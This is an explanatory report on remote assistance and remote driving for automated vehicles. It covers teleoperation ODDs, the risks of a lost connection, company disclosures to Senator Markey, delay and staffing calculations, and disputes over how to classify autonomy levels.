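Reaction time matters so much because the follower keeps travelling at full speed until it brakes. If both vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, their braking distances are the same, so the gap between them shrinks only by the distance the follower covers before braking. At 50 km/h, that is 14 metres for a one-second reaction time and 28 metres for two seconds. Any driver who follows more closely than that will hit the car in front.

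These percentages are not crash rates, because Brettin and colleagues did not model how often connections fail or how often someone follows closely, and many of the starting scenes are consecutive frames of the same two vehicles. They also assumed that the following car has no automatic emergency braking. The reaction times of 2 and 2.5 seconds come from sources that aim to cover nearly all drivers, so a typical driver would probably react faster. The simulation does support the narrower claim that such collisions are plausible in everyday traffic. The driver behind gets no warning, since a lost connection is invisible from outside.

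Braking more gently reduces the danger from behind but increases the danger in front. The vehicle needs more room to stop, and without working steering it may leave its lane. Driver assistance cannot solve this problem. Automatic emergency braking only reduces the harm from an imminent collision, and features at SAE Levels 1 and 2 rely on a driver, who in this case has just lost contact with the vehicle.

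Official documents treat the straight stop differently. ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), classes the straight stop and the in-lane stop as the two simplest types of minimal risk manoeuvre. Brettin, Salem and colleagues would not call a stop a minimal risk manoeuvre if the vehicle makes it without analysing its surroundings. BASt's group leaves open whether emergency braking is sufficient, especially on motorways.

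The British guide BSI Flex 1886, which covers technical aspects of remote operation such as connectivity, vehicle speed and the ODD, is closer to the Braunschweig position. Brettin and colleagues quote it as calling a straight stop "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios". The guide requires the vehicle to be able to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre safely by itself when the link degrades or fails. It also treats an ODD written for the particular class of remote operation as a critical part of the safety case, and describes handling lost connections as an area of research and development.

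Those clauses come from the first version of BSI's *System aspects for remote operation of vehicles* (2023), which BSI withdrew in September 2024. The current version, 2.0, is non-binding guidance. A companion guide, BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles*, provides a framework for identifying and performing a minimal risk manoeuvre when a system degrades or fails.

### A teleoperation ODD

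Brettin, Salem and colleagues propose a separate ODD for teleoperation. Under their proposal, a person may assist or drive a vehicle remotely only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without that person. They use "teleoperation" for both remote assistance and remote driving, so the term covers scenes at both the supervision and teleoperation levels.

Either the ADS or a separate system could perform the manoeuvre. The researchers prefer a separate system because the ADS is by definition unreliable outside its ODD. ISO 23793-1, by contrast, treats the manoeuvre as a function of the ADS. Germany's remote-driving regulation requires a function that performs the manoeuvre but doesn't specify its design.

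The proposal distinguishes four driving modes:

| Who is driving or guiding | Where | If a fault occurs or the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| ADS | Inside its ODD | The vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| Remote operator | Inside the teleoperation ODD | The vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| ADS | Outside its ODD | Undefined |
| Remote operator | Outside the teleoperation ODD | Undefined |

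Only the first two modes belong to the proposal, and the vehicle can switch between them where the two ODDs overlap. When the ADS approaches the edge of its ODD, it can make a planned handover to an operator if the road ahead lies within the teleoperation ODD. Otherwise, it has to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre before leaving its ODD. The dangerous case is when the ADS does not detect the edge and drives on.

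A remote operator who approaches the edge of the teleoperation ODD has similar choices. The operator can return control to the ADS or let the vehicle stop, but may also fail to notice the edge. Unlike the ADS, the operator can also choose to cross it. Brettin and colleagues advise against this but suggest that emergencies may justify it, such as a passenger in immediate danger or a rescue during a natural disaster. BASt's group similarly points out that during floods and forest fires, water or smoke on the road can take automated buses out of their ODD just when people need them most.

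The vehicle may also switch in and out of the ODD many times a minute when conditions fluctuate around a limit, such as a network delay of 250 milliseconds. Brettin and colleagues leave this problem to future work in control engineering. A common remedy is to use two thresholds. For example, the vehicle can leave the ODD when the delay reaches 250 milliseconds and re-enter only when it falls below 200.

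Under the proposal, the vehicle may enter the construction site only if the operator can get it through and the vehicle can stop safely by itself at any point along the way. If it can't stop safely by itself, it has to wait outside or take another route, even if the operator could easily drive it through.

The paper's worked example is a German motorway with a speed limit of 80 km/h. Both the ADS and the teleoperation system can handle it in dry weather, only the teleoperation system can handle rain, and neither can handle snow. The authorities could permit the vehicle in summer, with a remote operator taking over when it rains, and refuse permission in winter.

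Brettin and colleagues write that if it does snow in summer, the ADS can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre as the snow begins. This works only if the vehicle detects the snow early and stops before conditions become too bad for it. The ADS in this example is not designed for rain, so the vehicle needs another system that is designed to stop it in rain.

The researchers acknowledge that, under their idea, teleoperation cannot make up for everything the software cannot do. The stopping system has to handle the same workers, cones and narrow lanes that led the developer to exclude construction sites from the ADS's ODD. They also acknowledge that a system able to do this is an SAE Level 4 system, since no driver is available as a fallback. This weakens one of the main reasons for using teleoperation, which is to avoid building Level 4 automation for such places. The task is still narrower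 than driving through the site, because the system only has to stop.

In return, safety would no longer depend on the radio link. Developers cannot guarantee a perfect connection, because it depends on masts and network traffic they do not control. If the vehicle can always stop safely by itself, they can manage the link through ordinary quality management and apply the strict safety requirements to a component inside the vehicle. However, the paper is conceptual and does not design or test the stopping system. It also leaves open what a good minimal risk manoeuvre for a teleoperated vehicle would look like.

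The effect on scene levels is easier to see with the risk formula. The risk of passing a scene at the teleoperation level, R(T), has two parts:

R(T) = C + p × H

C is the risk while the connection works, p is the probability that it fails during the passage, and H is the expected harm if it does. In an invented example, C is 0.4, p is 0.001 and the risk limit is 1. If the vehicle can stop safely by itself, H might be 100, and the total is 0.5. If it can only brake blindly, H might be 2,000, and the total is 2.4. The same construction site would be a teleoperation scene for the first vehicle, but the second should not enter it.

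A network that failed a tenth as often would reduce the second vehicle's risk to 0.6, within the limit. Brettin and colleagues would still keep it out, because their rule does not let a low p make up for a high H. This makes the rule stricter than the formula, and the difference matters most where a fleet has good coverage but little evidence about rare failures.

### Other ways to draw the boundary

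Most other approaches try to make a lost connection less likely. In 2023, Hans and colleagues proposed approving remote driving region by region. As Brettin and colleagues summarise the process, the operator first checks local features such as speed limits, then uses a model to predict how often the connection will fail. Tests of the connection, the vehicle system and the remote driver follow. Monitoring continues after approval, and if something changes, the vehicle goes into a minimal risk state until someone has re-evaluated the region.

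The prediction model is needed because measuring the failure rate directly would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that a connection fails less than once in 100,000 kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about 300,000 kilometres without a failure. It would have to repeat much of this work whenever the network changed significantly.

Neumeier and Facchi (2019), also summarised by Brettin and colleagues, plan routes only along roads with sufficient network performance and adjust the vehicle's speed to that performance. Their speed limits also account for the distance to the vehicle ahead, the braking distance and curves. With a delay of a quarter of a second, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres before the operator sees what has happened, compared with 2.1 metres at 30 km/h. A lower speed also makes a collision less severe, so this approach reduces H as well as C. It does not enable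 the vehicle to choose a safe place to stop.

The free corridor, developed by researchers in Munich, deals with H directly. The operator's screen shows the path the vehicle would follow while braking if the connection were lost, and the operator must keep that path clear at all times. The vehicle therefore needs only enough automation to steer along that path.

Brettin, Braun and colleagues see several problems with the corridor. A long one may be impossible to keep clear among parked cars or roadworks, or it may force the operator to drive very slowly. A short one requires hard braking, which brings back the danger of being hit from behind. A pedestrian hidden by a parked van can also step into a corridor that looked empty, but human drivers and automated systems also face this problem. The corridor is a useful addition to a remote driving system, but it would be weakest at a construction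 site, where help is most likely to be needed.

Two ideas from automated driving divide up the ODD itself. Colwell and colleagues (2018) proposed the restricted operational domain, a smaller part of the ODD in which a vehicle can continue after a fault. For example, if a sensor failure reduces how far the vehicle can detect objects, it may still be able to drive in that smaller domain and perhaps finish its trip. Similarly, in its *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), the engineering company HORIBA MIRA expects that one system may have several ODD definitions, which its developers combine to deal with faults or bad weather. Brettin and colleagues instead want the vehicle to go straight to a minimal risk condition when something fails.

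Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) divided the ODD into micro-ODDs, each with its own driving behaviour. One might cover long stretches of dry road at 50 km/h, and another icy roads, where the vehicle drives more slowly and carefully. A fleet operator could assign a provisional scene level to each micro-ODD in advance. If slowing down can keep the risk on ice within the limit, the scene stays at the autonomy level.

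The closest parallel to a scene level that depends on both machine and person comes from shipping. Rødseth and colleagues (2021) proposed an "operational envelope" for ships, which extends the ODD to include the human operators' abilities and the available fallbacks. By contrast, the teleoperation ODD excludes the operator's abilities from the safety argument by design, because the operator may be unreachable when the vehicle has to stop.

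### What a list of conditions can settle

An ODD is more useful for ruling levels out than for choosing between those that remain. Its usefulness for labelling also depends on how detailed it is. Betz and colleagues use two motorway categories, only one of which includes construction sites. If a developer lists only "motorway", the ODD doesn't show that roadworks may need a person.

In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, Hans and Walter (2025) considered whether remote assistance or remote driving would better support an SAE Level 4 lorry that travels mainly on motorways between freight depots. They compared the two for the conditions in each layer of a German six-layer model: the road, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes, moving objects, the environment, and communication.

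They favour remote driving for temporary changes such as construction sites, where a person can quickly make sense of conflicting markings and people holding signs. They say remote assistance can begin only after the lorry has stopped, which may disrupt traffic. They consider assistance sufficient at toll and weigh stations, where the lorry moves slowly and staff give instructions. Sudden movements by other road users usually leave no time for either kind of help, so the ADS has to respond alone, as the taxi did with the stag. Remote driving suits poor visibility to some extent, and remote assistance suits planning a route around bad weather.

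Remote assistance can tolerate a short interruption in communication while the vehicle is standing still, but remote driving needs a fast and stable connection throughout. The ODD for remote driving may therefore break up into what the two researchers call "ODD-Islands", patches of good coverage separated by gaps that only the ADS can cross.

Hans and Walter reached these conclusions by reasoning about one type of transport, without measurements. Hans also works for Vay. Their preference for remote driving at construction sites depends on whether the vehicle can stop safely if the connection fails, which they do not examine there. Their layers are still useful for checking what each attribute can contribute to a label.

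| ODD attribute | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Without a link, only autonomy or stopping remains | Which level the scene needs when the link is good |
| Weather and light | Rules out any level at which the system was not designed for the conditions | Whether a person can see more than the software |
| Road type and speed limit | May rule out remote driving, as on faster roads in Las Vegas | Whether the vehicle needs help on the roads that remain |
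| Roadworks and other temporary structures | Warns that the vehicle may need a person | Whether a confirmation is enough or the person must supply a path |
| Types of road users | Shows whether pedestrians or cyclists may be present | What a particular person intends or is signalling |

Such a list can't fully capture gestures, because the level depends on what the gesture means. A developer could add "person directing traffic" as an attribute and have the vehicle call for help whenever it detected one. But the attribute would be the same whether a police officer waved the taxi across a junction or sent it over the pavement, and those two scenes can be at different levels.

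An improvised detour can stop an automated vehicle even when every listed attribute of the scene is within its ODD. In the Birmingham example, the taxi's ODD might include car parks, daylight, dry weather and pedestrians, but the taxi would still be stuck without a map. The developer could not have listed the diversion in advance if the staff invented it that morning.

*Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (2023) describes a form of assistance in which a remote person modifies the ODD so that the vehicle can consider actions it would not normally take. Whether a scene is inside the ODD then depends partly on the help the vehicle has already received, so the ODD can no longer determine how much help the vehicle needs.

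A labeller can still use the ODDs as a first filter and estimate the risk only for the levels that remain. Suppose a taxi designed for rain meets the police officer in wet weather, but its remote driving and remote path-setting are approved only for dry weather. The labeller can rule out the teleoperation level without considering the officer's gesture. If the officer waves the taxi straight on, a remote person can confirm this, and the scene is at the supervision level. If the officer points to the pavement and the software cannot plan a way over it, no permitted level is left, and the taxi has to stay where it is or turn round.

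## What do remote staff do for driverless vehicles today, and how fast can they respond?

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of automated vehicles who helps their vehicles from a distance, how often and how quickly. Waymo replied on 17 February that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any given time, that they work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that they advise the cars without steering them (The Star, 2026, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, a Reuters report). Markey's office later published all seven replies in one file, which starts with the reply from Aurora, a developer of driverless lorries (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*), followed by letters from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

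Markey is a critic of the industry, and the companies chose what to tell him. Their letters are therefore better evidence of what remote staff are allowed to do than of how well they do it.

### What each company lets a person do

A Waymo car contacts remote staff when its software finds a situation ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently continue without an answer. The question goes to an agent certified for that type of request. Nobody watches a particular car between requests. Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean. For others, such as how to get around an obstacle, the agent may suggest a path. According to Waymo's letter, the software keeps performing the entire driving task and can reject or delay the suggestion. In one of the company's videos, a car holds back from a suggested route that a cyclist is about to enter. The software usually resolves its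 question before the agent answers.

Waymo's Event Response Team, a senior team in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the hard shoulder of a fast road, an agent on the team can also use a tool to prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo wrote that nobody had yet used the tool outside training.

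Zoox, another robotaxi operator, calls its remote staff "tacticians". They monitor the fleet but join a particular drive only when the car requests help. The tactician then has the same view and sound as the automated driving system (ADS), and can also see its planned next move. The tactician can assess the scene or suggest a path, but the ADS decides whether and how to use that input.

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. Either the car or a passenger can call for help. Tesla's letter lists more tools than the other companies' letters do. Its operators can talk to the passenger, unlock the doors, restart systems, change a waypoint or the destination, alter the car's path, and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. If all of this fails, they can drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph. The letter gives two different conditions for taking over, a standstill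 in one place and a speed of 2 mph or less in another. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it on foot.

A person drives Vay's cars remotely from the start, so the cars don't need to request help. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes the company's station in Las Vegas. The remote driver has a steering wheel, pedals, three screens and headphones that play sound from the street. The screens also show the current delay and the car's projected path, with a one-metre margin on each side to allow for hazards such as doors opening on parked cars. If the delay exceeds a set threshold, the system can bring the car to a minimal risk condition.

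| Company | Who starts the contact | What the person receives | What the person may send | Who performs the driving task | Scene levels served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The car | Its question and images of the scene | An answer or a suggested path; for the Event Response Team, also a prompt to creep at 2 mph | ADS | Supervision and teleoperation |
| Zoox | The car | What the ADS sees, hears and intends | An assessment or a suggested path | ADS | Supervision and teleoperation |
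| Tesla | The car or a passenger | Video, sound and vehicle data | Advice, waypoints, a new path, short nudges; as a last resort, steering and speed | ADS, except during direct control | Supervision and teleoperation |
| Vay | Nobody; a person drives throughout | Video, street sound, speed and delay | Steering and speed | Remote driver | Teleoperation |

Waymo and Zoox use a single name for work that spans two scene levels. An agent who confirms that the traffic lights are out is helping at the supervision level, while one who suggests a way around an obstacle is helping at the teleoperation level. People disagree about whether suggesting a path counts as driving. Vay is easier to classify because its cars have no ADS, so a person must steer them even on an empty street.

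A car's request for remote help may need only supervision, or it may need a human-made path. Motional's letter describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends its remote agent a proposed plan. The scene needs only supervision if the agent approves the plan, but it needs a human-made path if the agent instead proposes two lane changes to get past the blockage. Fleet operators therefore have to record the agent's response to classify the scene, because both cases start with the same request.

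The letters also show that the staff at Waymo, Zoox and Tesla are mostly deciders in Koopman's sense. Tesla's operators cannot connect to a car at will, because internal software assigns them to it. So none of these arrangements is designed to catch the error when a car confidently misreads a scene and sends no request for help.

### The industry's own guidance

Aurora and Waymo both base their accounts of remote assistance on that of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group affiliated with SAE International. The 2023 *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. It outlines the remote assistance process, gives examples of events that may prompt a request when a situation exceeds what the automated driving system (ADS) can do, and lists data that may help the ADS.

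The document is voluntary, and companies that follow it helped to write it. Aurora wrote to Markey that it had "led the charge" on the definitions. In 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against the document. The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance site and checked whether the agents' work counts as assistance rather than driving. Waymo reports that it passed. Such an audit can show that a company trains and organises its staff as the document recommends, but it does not measure how often the agents' answers are right.

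SAE International's newer *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), published on 25 August, covers the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants for driverless vehicles, and the human factors that affect the assistants' performance. It also aims to standardise how companies describe their programmes to outsiders.

The letters to Markey, written about six months earlier, show why that would help, because the companies train their remote staff differently. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. May Mobility starts with a "multi-day bootcamp", followed by a simulator exam and supervised practice with real vehicles, first off public roads and then on them. Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request and repeats the certification every six months. Working hours also differ. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts,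 day or night, whereas May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. None of the companies offered evidence that its arrangement produces fewer mistakes, so outsiders can't tell which differences matter.

### The figures and the refusals

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, combines the letters with follow-up correspondence. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Each delay in the table is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and remote staff.

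| Company | Remote staff | Location | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 on duty | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | No figure | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst |
| Tesla | No figure | Austin and Palo Alto | No figure |
| Motional | No figure | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back |
| May Mobility | "Relatively small number" | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
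| Nuro | No figure | United States | 200 ms |
| Aurora | No figure | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | No figure |

The companies gave several reasons for not disclosing how often remote staff receive requests. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and added that it is not very informative, because most requests resolve themselves. May Mobility argued that the numbers would mislead because companies count sessions differently. That is a fair reason not to rank companies by their numbers, since Waymo's count would include checks for a dirty cabin, for instance, and Aurora's lorries have no passengers. It is a weaker reason to publish no numbers at all, because a company could report requests by type and explain how it counts them.

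Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, a drop it attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. Because these figures are shares of all interactions, they don't show whether remote interactions became less frequent overall.

Only Waymo's figures allow an estimate of vehicles per remote agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which is about 43 for each of the 70 agents on duty. The ratio is lower when parked or charging cars are excluded, and higher when only agents who answer driving questions are counted, because the 70 include the Event Response Team. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes almost 300 full-time employees working 40 hours a week, before accounting for holidays.

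Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* includes a comment that treats the ratio of agents to cars as proof that the software handles the vast majority of situations without human input. The ratio does rule out the possibility that people are secretly driving the fleet. Waymo's cars cover more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. Even at an average speed of 30 mph, that takes about 800 cars in motion at once, far too many for 70 people to steer.

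The number of agents is much weaker evidence of how often the cars request help. Waymo writes that an interaction typically lasts only seconds. If each one took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could answer 8,400 requests an hour. The fleet completes about 2,400 trips an hour, so that would be enough to answer three or four requests per trip. The same staffing would also suit a fleet that needs help once every ten trips and keeps spare staff for busy periods. Telling these cases apart would require the request rate, which Waymo does not disclose.

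According to the same comment, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, partly for safety and partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the rule. This ratio reflects what officials will accept, so it doesn't measure how much help Chinese robotaxis need. The type of help may differ too. Waymo says in its letter to Markey that, unlike Waymo, some US and Chinese companies use remote driving, which requires one person for each moving car.

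### Delay and response time

The delays in the table cover only the time it takes to send data between the vehicle and the remote person. A full response takes much longer, because the person must also understand the images, decide and enter an answer. Waymo puts the average time from request to response at "a matter of seconds".

Markey's office criticises Waymo for its centres in the Philippines, partly because their delay is two-thirds longer than that of the US centres, a difference of 0.1 seconds each way. If a complete response took ten seconds, moving the agent from Manila to Michigan would shorten it by about 2%, which hardly matters for a car that is standing still and waiting for advice. The office also objects that agents there hold Philippine driving licences instead of US ones, and that foreign law may govern the data they handle.

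Delay matters far more when a person steers remotely. The office cites 2019 research in which even a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous, and notes that neither research nor any federal standard has set a similar limit for remote assistance. Tesla's silence on delay therefore matters more than Aurora's, since Aurora's design does not allow anyone to drive its lorries remotely. Tesla's 10 mph cap reduces the risk, because a car at that speed travels only about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla also checks connection quality before the car accepts any commands.

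Several companies told Markey that their vehicles pull over or stop if they lose contact with the remote person. His office takes this as a sign that the vehicles depend on timely human help. They do need that help to continue the trip, but not necessarily to stay safe. Aurora says it requires that an unanswered request not affect the safety of the lorry, which would, for example, pull off the motorway. The distinction between continuing the trip and staying safe is harder to maintain for a car that waits in a traffic lane. *Guiding, not Driving* and other work on remote operation assume that a person may be in another session when the request arrives. Meanwhile, the stationary car can hold up buses or, in cases that *When Stopping Fails* collects, an ambulance.

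### Joining a scene halfway through

Unlike a driver in the seat, a remote assistant usually has not watched the last few minutes of the trip. *Guiding, not Driving* presents a tablet interface designed with this problem in mind. A bar at the top shows the traffic rules that apply, recent road signs, hazards ahead and who currently controls the car. Below it, the operator sees the car from behind, in its surroundings, next to a short menu of commands such as "bypass from left" or "wait".

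The menu saves time because each reason for stopping, such as a fallen branch, has its own set of commands. This works only if the car correctly identifies why it is stuck, which the designers assume it usually will. If the car mistakes a police roadblock for a stationary obstacle, the menu will show the operator commands for driving around it.

Fourteen experienced teleoperators tried a prototype of the interface, made of 175 linked screens from simulated scenes, in three situations: police blocking the road, merging into heavy traffic, and stationary obstacles. Such a prototype can reasonably test whether experts understand and accept a design, but not how quickly they would grasp a live scene, because the traffic on a prepared screen does not keep moving while the operator thinks.

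The companies have better data but haven't published it. Waymo judges its agents by correctness and handling time, and Motional records how long its agents take to connect and to resolve a request. Waymo's "matter of seconds" is an average that doesn't separate requests about a dirty cabin from those about a blocked junction. A fleet operator who wants to label scenes needs the slowest response times rather than the average, because they determine how long a car may have to block the road. If most answers take three seconds but one in fifty takes a minute, the operator has to plan for the minute.

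### Errors in remote driving

Remote driving has better public evidence, mainly from Vay. Hans and Adamy analysed 14,292 kilometres that 25 trainee remote drivers drove in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. A safety driver sat in the car and could override the trainee with the wheel or the pedals. Hans and Adamy counted only interventions that a trainee's own error had made necessary, excluding those caused by technical failures or other people's mistakes. There were 183, or about one every 78 kilometres, which is about every three and a half hours at the cars' average speed of 22 km/h.

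Most cases were minor. In the largest group, with 104 cases, other road users would have had to react, though without an emergency manoeuvre, or the trainee would have committed a lesser offence, such as missing a stop sign. The researchers saw a significant chance of damage to the car in only two cases, and did not expect serious injury in either. They had to judge what would have happened, because the safety driver stepped in first. Hans also works in Vay's operational safety department.

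The errors fell steeply with practice. Drivers with less than 200 kilometres of remote driving needed significantly more interventions than those with more, especially for braking late at signs and reacting late to other road users or obstacles. The errors levelled off after about 400 to 500 kilometres, and the difference between drivers with 200 to 500 kilometres and those with 500 to 800 was not statistically significant.

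Braking was the main difficulty. In a second set of recordings, covering 2,644 kilometres and 20 drivers, Hans and Adamy found 558 cases of braking harder than 2.5 m/s². When a driver braked late for a stop sign or red light, the car was travelling faster than 12 mph in 89% of cases. Of the 19 drivers who filled in a questionnaire, 11 named braking as a challenge. Remote drivers can't feel how strongly the car is slowing down and have to read it from a display. Some learned to compensate, and one described lifting off the accelerator a few metres before braking seemed necessary. The study didn't compare them with people driving the same streets from inside the car, so it doesn't show how much of the harsh braking was due to driving remotely.

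The learning curve is a problem for fleets that use remote driving as a last resort. A Vay driver can cover 400 kilometres in a few weeks of training, but an operator who drives a stuck robotaxi 20 metres at a time will never reach that distance on real streets. The low speed helps, since most of the harsh braking at signs and traffic lights in Hans and Adamy's recordings began at 12 mph or more, but operators still need practice judging distances on a screen. *What is worse than a back seat driver?* (2026), a paper on the human factors of remote assistance, driving and monitoring, asks designers and regulators to stop discussing whether people can operate vehicles remotely and to work out under what conditions they should.

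### How a correct answer becomes wrong

A remote assistant can read the scene correctly and still give a bad answer, because the scene can change before the answer reaches the car. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists examples. If a car asks whether it can enter a junction before a pedestrian reaches the crossing, the right answer may change from "proceed" to "stop" by the time the reply arrives. The same can happen with a gap in oncoming traffic or a cyclist ahead of a narrowing lane.

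They define the delay τ as everything between the car's question and the resulting action, including the person's thinking time. An answer a, given for a scene at time t, is acceptable if

S(a, τ) = P(no collision at time t + τ) > 1 − λ

Here λ is the highest collision probability the system tolerates. The formula evaluates the person's answer using the scene in which it will take effect, not the scene the person saw.

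People are poor at correcting for the delay in their heads, so LAVQA does it for them. The software predicts where other vehicles may be after the delay, divides the road into a grid, and calculates the collision probability for each cell. The operator sees the result as a coloured layer over a view from above, with dangerous areas in red. These areas grow or shift as the delay increases.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 100 runs for each combination of manoeuvre, delay and method. In every run, another vehicle was on course to conflict with the car. A program stood in for the human operator and called off the manoeuvre if it perceived a collision probability above 0.3. In the baseline condition, the program judged the scene as if its answer would take effect immediately. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

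| Manoeuvre | Method | 200 ms delay | 300 ms delay | 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging with oncoming traffic | Baseline | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | LAVQA | 16% | 37% | 66% |
| Right turn | Baseline | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| | LAVQA | 9% | 34% | 73% |
| Left turn | Baseline | 49% | 46% | 54% |
| | LAVQA | 12% | 16% | 37% |

(For the left turn, the paper's own table has the first two baseline values the other way round, but its text and its calculated ratios fit the order given here.)

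The headline result, cutting collisions by a factor of almost nine, comes from the right turn at 200 milliseconds. At 400 milliseconds, the factor drops to between 1.3 and 1.5 for all three manoeuvres. The absolute collision rates don't apply to real fleets because the researchers arranged the conflicts and the simulated car checked only whether an answer was physically feasible and up to date. A tolerated collision probability of 30% would also be far too high on a street.

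The tested delays are the more serious limitation. The paper defines τ to include the person's thinking time, but no one reads a question, studies a junction and answers within 400 milliseconds, which is roughly how long the signals alone take for the round trip. LAVQA's advantage was already disappearing at less than half a second, so it would probably shrink further with a realistic delay of several seconds.

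The experiment is therefore most useful as a guide to which questions a car should ask remote staff. They can tell it whether a lorry is parked or queuing, because that answer stays true for minutes, but an answer about whether the gap in the oncoming lane is large enough goes out of date almost immediately. With the double-parked lorry, the person confirmed that it was parked, and the taxi chose the gap itself. If a car can't pass without such a short-lived answer from a person, the scene isn't a supervision scene, because nobody can answer in time. The car then has to judge the gap itself or wait.

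Companies have safeguards against outdated answers. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, and all seven companies told Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would ignore guidance based on old images if it conflicted with reality. Having the car recheck its surroundings works well when a cyclist has moved into its path, because the car can detect the cyclist. It works less well when the remote agent has misread what something means, and the car often asks for help because it is unsure of exactly that. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into an incident in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after acting on wrong information from an agent.

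### A staffing example

The time a car waits for a free person can exceed all the other delays combined. In a hypothetical example, a fleet has 1,000 vehicles on the road, each vehicle sends one request every two hours, and each request occupies a person for 90 seconds. The resulting 500 requests an hour take 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours, of work, so an average of 12.5 people are busy at any time.

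Thirteen people might seem enough, but requests do not arrive evenly. Call centres use a standard formula, Erlang C, to calculate the probability that a caller has to wait. It assumes that requests arrive independently of each other, that their length varies randomly, and that staff answer them in order. The average wait is then

average wait = probability of waiting × 90 seconds ÷ (staff − 12.5)

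| Staff on duty | Share of time they are busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 96% | 85% | 152 seconds |
| 15 | 83% | 40% | 14 seconds |
| 18 | 69% | 10% | 2 seconds |

With 15 people, 60% of requests get an immediate answer. The others wait 36 seconds on average, and about 38 requests an hour wait more than a minute. A wait that long is acceptable if the car has stopped in a car park, but might not be if it has stopped on a tram line. Three more people would almost eliminate the waiting, but everyone would then be idle for nearly a third of the shift.

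If requests rise fivefold, to 2,500 an hour, answering them all would take 62.5 people, but 15 people can answer only 600 an hour. At first the queue grows by about 32 cars a minute. If each waiting car stands still and sends no further requests, about 270 of the 1,000 cars are stationary after ten minutes and about 550 after half an hour. A car that joins the queue at ten minutes waits about 25 minutes. The number of stationary cars settles at around 760, because the 240 still moving send as many requests as the staff can answer. Doubling the staff to 30 would still leave about 520 cars stationary.

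The independence assumption fails in such a surge because one event makes many cars request help at once. Waymo (2026) reported to the California regulator that requests to confirm dark traffic lights lengthened its response times after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. A ratio of vehicles to staff that works on an ordinary day is therefore a poor guide to the staffing needed during such an event.

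A fleet operator that normally needs 15 people can hardly keep 63 on duty in case of a surge, so it has to reduce demand. Zoox tracks in real time how busy its tacticians are. If they approach their limit, it brings in more staff, transfers sessions to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. Taking cars out of service works quickly in the example, because a car that parks before it gets stuck sends no more requests.

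The other option is to reduce the number of requests. If the software could resolve four out of five requests in the extra-busy hour by itself, 500 would remain, and the original 15 people could handle them. Waymo can now mark an area as having no power, which gives its cars enough context to send fewer requests about dark traffic lights. This reclassifies many junctions from supervision to autonomy at once. The risk of crossing them without human supervision must then be within the limit, even when staff are short.

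## Where are the boundaries between the levels disputed?

Engineers disagree about whether a driverless taxi is autonomous if it crosses a town with nobody watching it but calls its operations centre twice on the way. They also disagree about whether the person who answers the calls is advising the taxi or driving it, which depends on the taxonomy used.

### A vehicle that can call for help

The argument for calling the taxi autonomous is that it gets help only in response to an event and can stay safe without it. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice, published by SAE International, describes a vehicle that brings itself into a minimal risk condition when circumstances exceed what its automated driving system (ADS) can handle. It can then request guidance, but the person who answers has no direct control. Waiting for such a request is also different from monitoring the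 vehicle. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) makes this distinction for people who must respond to a system's alerts, explaining that a person who notices a ringing telephone has not necessarily been monitoring it. The comparison suits an operations centre just as well.

The case against is that the service would not run without its staff. Koopman writes that remote assistance sessions are frequent and that completely hands-off operation was never a realistic expectation. One of his six human roles is standby, which means staying alert enough to take up another role in time. He also argues that a "decider", who answers a vehicle's questions, shares responsibility for safety. The software requests an answer when its confidence is too low to act without one, so the answer affects what the vehicle does, and a wrong answer can cause a crash.

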